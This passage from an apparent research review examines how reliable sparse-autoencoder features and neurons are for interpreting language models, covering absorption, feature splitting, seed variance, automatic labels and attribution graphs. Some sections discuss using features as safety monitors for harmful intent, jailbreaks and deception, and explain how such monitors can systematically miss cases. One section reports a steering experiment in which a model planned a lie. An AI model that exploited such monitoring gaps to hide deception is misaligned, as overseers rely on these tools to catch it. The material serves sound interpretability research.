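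Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts a case only if the main features do not fire at all and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, instead measures how much of the dictionary's representation of the first letter comes from absorbing features. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEBench can also detect partial absorption, in which the general feature still fires but more weakly.

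*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports SAEBench absorption scores of 36.3, 33.1 and 26.3 for ordinary dictionaries at three layers of Gemma 2 2B, where lower is better. The reported spread was around 20 points at each layer, so these averages are imprecise. The dictionaries also explained an unusually small share of the variance, only 16–21%, and dictionaries that explained more might have different scores.

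### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first *m* features of the whole. Every one of them has to reconstruct the activation by itself:

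$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \right\|^2 + \text{a term that revives dead features}$$

Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and 𝓜 is the set of dictionary sizes. Suppose the smallest dictionary includes "starts with S" but not "short". If the "starts with S" feature fires on "short", it reconstructs **s** and leaves a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the squared error is 2. The smallest dictionary therefore has a higher error when the feature doesn't fire, whatever the larger ones contain.

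In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature that fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In an ordinary autoencoder with about three times as many features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. In artificial data where specific concepts always came with general ones, an ordinary autoencoder had the same gaps, but a Matryoshka autoencoder kept the general features active.

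Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B also had much less absorption than ordinary ones, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the reduction substantial but says nesting does not fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders. For example, if the sizes are fixed and a general feature first appears in the same dictionary as a specific one, nothing in the objective stops the specific feature from absorbing the general one. The main absorption test concerns spelling, so we don't know how much nesting would help with concepts like deception.

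### Sensitivity to similar text

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without relying on a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. They then counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

Most of the features tested from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B responded well to new passages similar to those that already activated them. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. A feature with a clear label may therefore miss text that fits the label. Across seven kinds of dictionary, average sensitivity, the share of similar passages on which a feature fires, fell as the dictionaries grew.

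A low score could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check this, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, close to the 83% for other passages that activated the feature.

The results look much better than those of Anthropic's test with relevant snippets, but Anthropic started from a broad concept, such as brain sciences, while Tian and colleagues started from passages that already activated the feature. A "deception" feature that responded only to betrayal in fiction could get a perfect score on their test, because the language model would write more stories about betrayal. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a feature misses instances of its concept than a high score is that it catches them all. Tian and colleagues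 also left out rare features and those that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, and they acknowledge that the remaining features may be simpler than average.

### The reliability of automatic labels

Automatic labels usually get little human checking. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability experts check labels from a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had explanations from three language models and several automatic scores. Each expert sorted about 90 to 110 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

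By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features had good explanations. The experts attributed most failures to the dictionary rather than to the model that wrote the labels, because the features fired on passages with no pattern that the experts could find. When Kim and colleagues relied only on thresholds for automatic scores, they misclassified 58% of the features with no clear pattern as well explained.

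These percentages are rough because the classifiers often disagreed with a reference set of 233 features, and that set reflects one researcher's judgement, aided by a language model. Even an accurate label can mislead. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked reasonable by itself, and the expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features. The experts found few such pairs, but the default setting selected only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.4, and it would probably have missed a case like "short".

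Average scores for a whole dictionary can also mislead because, as Smith and colleagues point out, they usually give every feature equal weight, however often it fires. Suppose a dictionary had 990 interpretable features that each fire on one token in 100,000, and 10 uninterpretable ones that each fire on a tenth of all tokens. It would score 99%, but only about 1% of the activations in ordinary text would come from interpretable features. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting the scores by how often each feature fires. Another post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a score weighted by how strongly a feature fires, which gives more weight to the activations that labels already fit best.

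*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench. The automatic label score was repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five measurements of the same dictionary. But when Chanin compared four similar designs, random differences between training runs and checkpoints affected this score more than the design did. Chanin could not test the score against known answers, because features in artificial data have no verbal meaning. Chanin advises against using two other measures, both based on ablating features, which sometimes gave a dictionary lower scores the longer it trained.

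### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well features detect user prompts with harmful intent. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for an out-of-distribution test. The test prompts came from different sources than the training prompts and included unfamiliar jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model complied with it, so the task was not just to predict refusal.

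The researchers expected features to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

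| Method | Training prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | above 0.999 |
| Probe on a single feature | failed to fit | worse than the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 features | fitted | distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | lower by about 0.001 | lower by about 0.05 |

The first dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, so the researchers fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, although the best single feature came close to the probe in some cases. Using five or more features closed most of the gap, but the remaining gap was larger on unfamiliar prompts, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

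The probe on the reconstructions could use everything the dictionary preserved, and it did not depend on any label. On unfamiliar prompts, it would misorder about one pair in twenty, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for the probe on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information about harmful intent that hardly mattered on the training prompts.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the poor performance of features:

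- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would then have no small set of features for it.
- The relevant concepts may be simple, but the dictionary may have learned them imprecisely.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts altogether.
- Features may represent accidental regularities just as well as the real signal, so a probe restricted to features has no reason to prefer the latter.

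They think a mixture of these explanations is likely. Better training could fix imprecise or missing features, but if harmful intent is not a simple combination of features, the method itself may be at fault. They also considered whether the concept was vague and dependent on the people who labelled the data, but then it is surprising that the linear probe generalised so well. They were no longer sure that even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe on such a task.

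*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a broader study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested probes under conditions where an ordinary one might struggle: little data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, or a difference between training and test data. Probes built on features sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve on the simpler methods alone. The two studies are not fully independent because they share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

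The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their own result alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups had also reported disappointing results for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat sparse autoencoder features at detecting deceptive behaviour. The team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, finding tasks where they outperform simpler methods should not be so hard. They also cited poor sensitivity as a reason for doubt. They did not call the method useless, and recommended that future work study its limitations instead of making small improvements to reconstruction and sparsity.

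### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The harmful-intent study also had a result in favour of features. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless training data included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the linear probe's excellent score depended partly on fixing a problem that features had exposed.

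Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem in the dataset using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar faults in datasets without using a sparse autoencoder, for example by running an ordinary probe over a large body of general text and reading the passages on which it responds most strongly. The advantage of features here may therefore be mainly convenience. Smith and colleagues' discovery also revealed little about the model, because the problem was in the dataset.

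A stronger argument for features is that a linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must first have thought of the concept. The DeepMind team had thousands of examples of harmful intent. Nobody has a comparable collection for a kind of deception that no one has noticed, but a dictionary might still have a feature for it. Researchers could then use the feature to find examples and train a probe on them, much as Peng and colleagues proposed for concepts in news headlines.

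Low sensitivity is less of a problem for this purpose. If a feature fires on 45% of instances and its misses are independent, the chance that it fires on at least one of five instances is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. But misses caused by absorption are not independent, because the "starts with S" feature never fires on "short". Researchers using a feature with this kind of gap might never find one form of deception, and a probe trained on the examples they did find could have the same gap.

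## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

A map of a model's computation describes how units combine, so they have to be units the model uses. Suppose two teams train dictionaries on the same layer of the same model. If features are the model's own units, both teams should find the same ones, apart from any that their dictionaries are too small to hold. But if their features differ because the teams chose different dictionary sizes, sparsity settings or random seeds, then the features partly reflect those choices.

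The hope that the lists would agree comes from the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions this assumption. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the units in such a catalogue canonical. A canonical set is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

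Steering a feature can change what a model writes even if another dictionary would divide the same activations differently, so a demonstration does not require canonical units. But if a map includes the claim that one feature activates another, and neither feature appears when someone retrains the dictionary, it is hard to know what in the model the claim describes.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace one feature from the smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues named this "feature splitting". In one of their examples, a dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on the digits, another mainly on the letters, and the third on strings that encoded readable text.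 Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The training loss explains why this happens. Suppose base64 text has a general direction of length 1, and each of its three varieties adds a perpendicular direction of its own with length 0.5. The dictionary can represent them in three ways:

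| Features in the dictionary | Features used up | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 1 | 0.25 | λ |
| General, plus one for each variety | 4 | 0 | 1.5λ |
| One combined feature for each variety | 3 | 0 | 1.12λ |

With λ at 0.4 and every feature at full strength, the losses are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.45. A small dictionary may have to settle for the general feature because it needs its other features elsewhere. A larger one can afford the three combined features, and it then has no feature for base64 in general. The option that keeps the general concept and its varieties as separate units always has a higher loss than the combined features, and it takes up more of the dictionary too. The model's activations are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the dictionary whether the model itself treats base64 as one thing or three. (Feature absorption has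 a similar cause, but there the general feature survives with gaps.)

Splitting would be fairly harmless if large dictionaries only added detail to small ones, because a researcher could then choose whichever level of detail suited the task.

### Stitching and decomposing dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested how dictionaries of different sizes relate to one another. For GPT-2 small, they trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer. They then added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching.

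Let **e** be the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error on some activation. Suppose the borrowed feature fires at strength *f* and has a direction **d** of length 1. Adding it changes the squared error by

$$\|\mathbf{e} - f\mathbf{d}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{e}\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

If *f* is 2 and the smaller dictionary has missed this part of the activation entirely, **e** · **d** is also 2, and adding the borrowed feature lowers the squared error by 4. If the smaller dictionary has already reconstructed this part, **e** · **d** is 0, and adding the feature means the part is counted twice, which raises the squared error by 4.

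Some features from the larger dictionary improved the smaller one's reconstruction when added to it, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers also removed the existing features that the added ones duplicated. A larger dictionary therefore contains both new information and replacements for what the smaller one already had, and counting its extra features doesn't show how many are of each kind.

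Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the first autoencoder's 49,152 directions. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The meta-SAE's features often resembled those that a smaller sparse autoencoder had learned directly from the model's activations.

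This result is good evidence that the features of a large dictionary aren't indivisible, but it doesn't establish that the smaller parts are the model's real units. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and it didn't test how the model uses them. Later layers might respond to the Einstein feature as a whole, for example to retrieve his birth date, even if its direction overlaps with the one for Germany. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for canonical units by other methods or choose a dictionary size to suit their task.

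### Training twice with different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired up features across the resulting dictionaries and counted a feature as shared if it was similar enough to its partner. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries also varied with the seed in tests on other layers, two more language models and a second dataset.

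One explanation for the 30% overlap is that the model has far more units than the dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection. Researchers can then estimate the number of units the way biologists estimate the size of an animal population, from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If every unit were equally likely to get a feature, a 30% overlap would imply about 437,000 units (131,000 / 0.3). The real number would be higher if some units were easier to find than others, because both runs would tend to find the easy ones, which would increase the overlap. If this explanation is right, most features could be genuine, and researchers could find more of them by combining several runs.

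The other reading is that many features are arbitrary. Each run might divide the same region of activation space in its own way, much as two people could divide a city into different neighbourhoods. More runs would produce more divisions without getting closer to a complete list. Stitching could help tell these readings apart, since adding a feature from one run to another run's dictionary should reduce reconstruction error if the second run missed that feature, but not if the feature only divides the same region differently. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the view that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose activations but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

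Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK dictionaries did, even at the same sparsity, but this doesn't mean their features are more accurate. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, TopK recovered more of the true directions than the other designs. An error that lowers the training loss, such as absorption, should also recur whatever the seed. Agreement between runs is therefore necessary for treating a feature as one of the model's own units, but it is only weak evidence that the feature is one.

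### A badly set number of active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active features per token, and that a dictionary trained with a different number learns the wrong features. Researchers have usually treated this number as a preference between simpler descriptions (fewer features) and better reconstructions (more features).

For example, suppose that "medical text" and "drug dose" have perpendicular directions of length 1. In 110 tokens, the first concept occurs alone 50 times, both occur together 50 times, and a dose occurs outside medical text 10 times. A dictionary with room for two features could learn the two true concepts, or it could learn "medical text" and "dose in medical text". The total squared error depends on how many features may be active at once:

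| Dictionary | One active feature allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "medical text" and "drug dose" | 50 | 0 |
| "medical text" and "dose in medical text" | 5 | 5 |

With only one active feature per token, the true concepts reconstruct the tokens much worse than the mixed feature does, because they can rebuild only half of each token where both occur. The mixed feature rebuilds those tokens perfectly and does poorly only on the ten others. With two active features, the true concepts give the better reconstruction. The mixed feature would probably be easy to label, since it would fire most strongly on doses in medical text, and nothing about it would suggest that the number of active features was set wrong.

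Allowing too many active features causes a different problem. If the two concepts never occur together but a TopK dictionary allows two active features, features in the directions (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) can rebuild either concept exactly when combined in different amounts. TopK has no penalty for using both, so training does not favor the true directions over these mixtures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observed both kinds of mixing and devised a measure to help find the right number of active features without knowing the true features. It found the correct number in toy models. In language models, it gave numbers close to those at which small groups of features worked best as probes. By this measure, most commonly used dictionaries have too few active features. Two dictionaries of the same size can therefore give different units because their designers chose different degrees of sparsity,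 and the sparser one may match the model's own units less closely.

### When autoencoders recover the true features

Even with the best settings, a standard autoencoder may not recover the right units. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the superposition hypothesis is true, so that each activation is a fixed linear mixture of sparse underlying features. They derive an explicit formula for the autoencoder that training should reach. This autoencoder generally fails to recover the underlying features in full unless they are extremely sparse. Recovery also requires the autoencoder to have enough features and to keep most of them inactive.

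The earlier example of three concepts in a plane shows why sparsity matters so much. Suppose each concept is present independently with probability *p*, always at strength 1. Keep the three directions fixed and multiply all the encoder weights by a number *g*. As before, *g* = 1 is correct for a concept on its own and *g* = 2 for a pair, while all three together cancel out. The average squared error is therefore

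$$3p(1-p)^2(1-g)^2 + 3p^2(1-p)\left(1-\tfrac{g}{2}\right)^2$$

and it is smallest at

$$g = \frac{2-p}{2-1.5p}$$

| Probability of each concept | Best *g* | Reading for one concept alone | Reading for each of two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.003 | 1.003 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The best *g* equals 1 only when *p* is zero. At any other probability, training introduces a small error on single concepts to reduce the error on pairs, so the readings are wrong for both. The directions are fixed in this example, so only the strengths are wrong, but training a real autoencoder can also move the directions.

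Cui and colleagues propose a weighted autoencoder as a remedy. An ordinary reconstruction loss treats every dimension of the activation equally, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by copying the observed mixture. They weight the dimensions differently, using a rule from their analysis, so that a low loss corresponds more closely to recovering the underlying features. This made features easier to interpret in their experiments. But they assume in their proof that a fixed set of underlying features exists, which is disputed for language models.

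### Cammarata's case for neurons

Researchers trained dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, argues that this impression was largely a misreading, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company whose steering tool DeLeeuw and colleagues used, and he co-wrote some of the papers that convinced the field that neurons were tangled.

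Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that fires on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as a case of unrelated concepts in one neuron, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. It is easy to find a description that covers any two things, so the new label needs to predict other cases, and it seems to. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes reduce its activity.

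Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones.

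For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and another 2–4% were not yet understood. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that the poles are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. Each neuron has two poles, so the share of whole neurons with one main job could be lower than 90%. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each end, and those two jobs could still differ.

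"One main job" is also a loose category, since it allows for small related offshoots. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, which Cammarata counts as related. The count depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditors ignore it, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata warns against taking the number as precise, and says he included it because early readers wanted a figure.

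The contrast with 2023 is therefore less dramatic than it looks. The automated project of Bills and colleagues that year, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, studied a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and found about 1.7% of its neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata used current AI tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The criterion is a larger source of uncertainty, because having one main meaning is an easier test to pass than the 2023 test, which required an explanation that predicted the neuron's activity well.

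### The replies

Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in his newsletter, thezvi, makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%. He considers the work solid but some of the excitement overdone. One OpenAI employee thought the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were reportedly more measured.

Neel Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. As a co-author of the paper on canonical units, he does not defend dictionary features as the true units either. He worries more that accurate labels for individual neurons can miss what the neurons do together. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a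 neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics reports that the new version clarifies that the InceptionV1 neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. The neuron's behaviour has a simple explanation, but you still couldn't tell from this neuron alone whether an image contained a cat.

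Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which parts of the model drive the neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Modes define a neuron's job better than the essay does, because they depend on the neuron's role in the computation and not just on whether a reader thinks the texts are related. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

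They also found that weak activations matter little. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the expert blocks, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This rise is modest but not negligible. In the earlier invented example, a 9% rise in loss was equivalent to training with a tenth of the compute, and on the same scale a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to training with about half. The average could also hide a larger decline in a particular skill.

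AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. That accuracy is good for a description but too low to detect rare events reliably. If a neuron fired in one passage in 1,000 and the judge made errors at the same rate on both kinds of passage, only about 2% of its positive predictions would be correct. In another test, predicted activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron, though only where it fires strongly. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore identify something that drives the neuron, but the neuron may not fire on every instance of the concept.

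Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron contributes the name "John" both when a prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The contribution is the same in both cases, although the neuron's inputs seem to mix computer security with the Bible. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions.

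### What this would mean for autoencoder results

If Cammarata is right, using neurons avoids the problems with dictionary size, sparsity and random seeds, because the model's training has already determined what the neurons are. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, since an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant. Dictionaries trained on MLP neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues built, would then lose much of their original purpose.

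The case for dictionaries on the residual stream would be less affected. Superposition and polysemanticity are separate ideas, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest must overlap with others even if every neuron has exactly one job. That would be superposition without polysemantic neurons, whereas Bricken and colleagues' four-context example had a polysemantic neuron without superposition. A researcher who copies a residual stream activation still has to separate the overlapping directions.

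Results from steering would also survive as demonstrations. Clamping the secrecy feature made Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie, whether or not secrecy is one of the model's units. What would change is how we interpret the feature. Cammarata expects "deception" to be a useful first description that covers several smaller parts, and thinks researchers will have to look at those parts to understand the behaviour. They could start by asking which neurons make a feature fire. Because the residual stream is a sum, the encoder's reading for feature *i* splits exactly into contributions:

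$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_n a_n\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_n) + \text{contributions from everything else}$$

Here *a*ₙ is the activation of neuron *n* in an earlier layer, and **v**ₙ is the vector it adds. "Everything else" includes the attention heads, which neuron labels don't cover. If a few neurons with related meanings supplied most of the reading, the feature would be a reasonable summary of something the model computes. If the reading came from hundreds of apparently unrelated neurons, that would be more reason to suspect that the dictionary had created the unit.

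Neurons may not make better monitors than dictionary features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In the DeepMind team's study, dictionary features also did worse than linear probes. Steering models with Shone and Dunlap's neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. None of this required a dictionary, so an autoencoder would have to offer something more to justify training it.

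Coverage would still be a problem, but it would be easier to measure. A model with a million neurons has two million poles. If 2–4% of them are not understood, a second route to lying could go unnoticed among those 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Even if every pole were understood, Nanda's example of the socks would still be a problem, because GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons.

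## From features to the computation that connects them

The active features in a dictionary trained on one layer of a language model represent intermediate results. Earlier layers have written these results into the residual stream, and later layers will use them to choose the next token. Even if every label is accurate, the features don't show how the earlier layers computed these results or how the later layers will use them.

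### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues took such a snapshot of Claude 3 Sonnet on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model can give the correct answer, Sacramento, which requires identifying where Bryant played, which state that is in, and that state's capital. The researchers ablated each active feature from their dictionary of about a million, one at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

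A search for the most active features would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation on the prompt, and the California feature ranked 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution.

The researchers also asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, now on "Boston", but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So which features matter depends on the question as well as its subject.

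The five features all come from the same layer, where one feature cannot cause another, so they do not form a causal chain from Bryant to the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and finally Sacramento. If the model inferred California from the Lakers, it did so in earlier layers, which this dictionary does not describe. It might instead have retrieved California directly from Bryant's name, with the Lakers feature adding some support for Sacramento later. The five ablation effects are compatible with either account.

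Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a baseline other than "Albany", the method sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, the important features described only the input or the output. The researchers suspect that most of the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer.

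### Obstacles to connecting features

There are at least three obstacles to the obvious next step, which is to train a dictionary at every layer and look for connections between them.

A model may spread a single computation over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Suppose that three successive layers each add 1 unit along the direction for "Denmark". A dictionary trained on one layer's output receives a weak signal of 1 and may miss it. A dictionary trained on the residual stream after all three layers receives the total of 3. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because of this, but that choice doesn't help when later layers have yet to finish the computation.

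Attention heads are another obstacle because they make the connections between features depend on the prompt. A head selects which earlier tokens to read from and copies information from them. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". A model can complete it by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". An account of only the copied information would explain that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but would leave out the interesting part, which is how the head selected that word.

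The third obstacle is interference between weights. If feature *s* writes the direction **d**ₛ into the residual stream, and a later feature *t* reads the stream with encoder weights **w**ₜ, the strength of their direct connection is

$$V_{st} = \mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{w}_t$$

The connection between two features is almost never exactly zero, because their directions overlap. Suppose a residual stream has 4,000 dimensions and 30 million features have random directions of length 1. Each feature would then have a connection larger than 0.05 in size to about 47,000 others by chance. Many of these pairs might never be active on the same text, in which case their connections would have no effect on what the model does. A researcher who looked only at the weights couldn't distinguish these connections from the ones that matter.

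### How an attribution graph is built

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that deals with some of these obstacles by studying one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024.

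The method uses transcoders instead of autoencoders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input, so *f*(**x**) ≈ **x**, while a transcoder learns to approximate the output of a layer's MLP on that input, so *f*(**x**) ≈ MLP(**x**). A transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, and its features are steps in the computation as well as descriptions of a result.

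Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If **x**^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations **a**^ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output **ŷ**^ℓ are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

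This design addresses computations spread across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. The result is easier to read but may be less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the per-layer graph but not in the cross-layer graph.

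Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Still, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that agreement was this low even though the model was relatively small. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the best transcoder for the 18-layer model.

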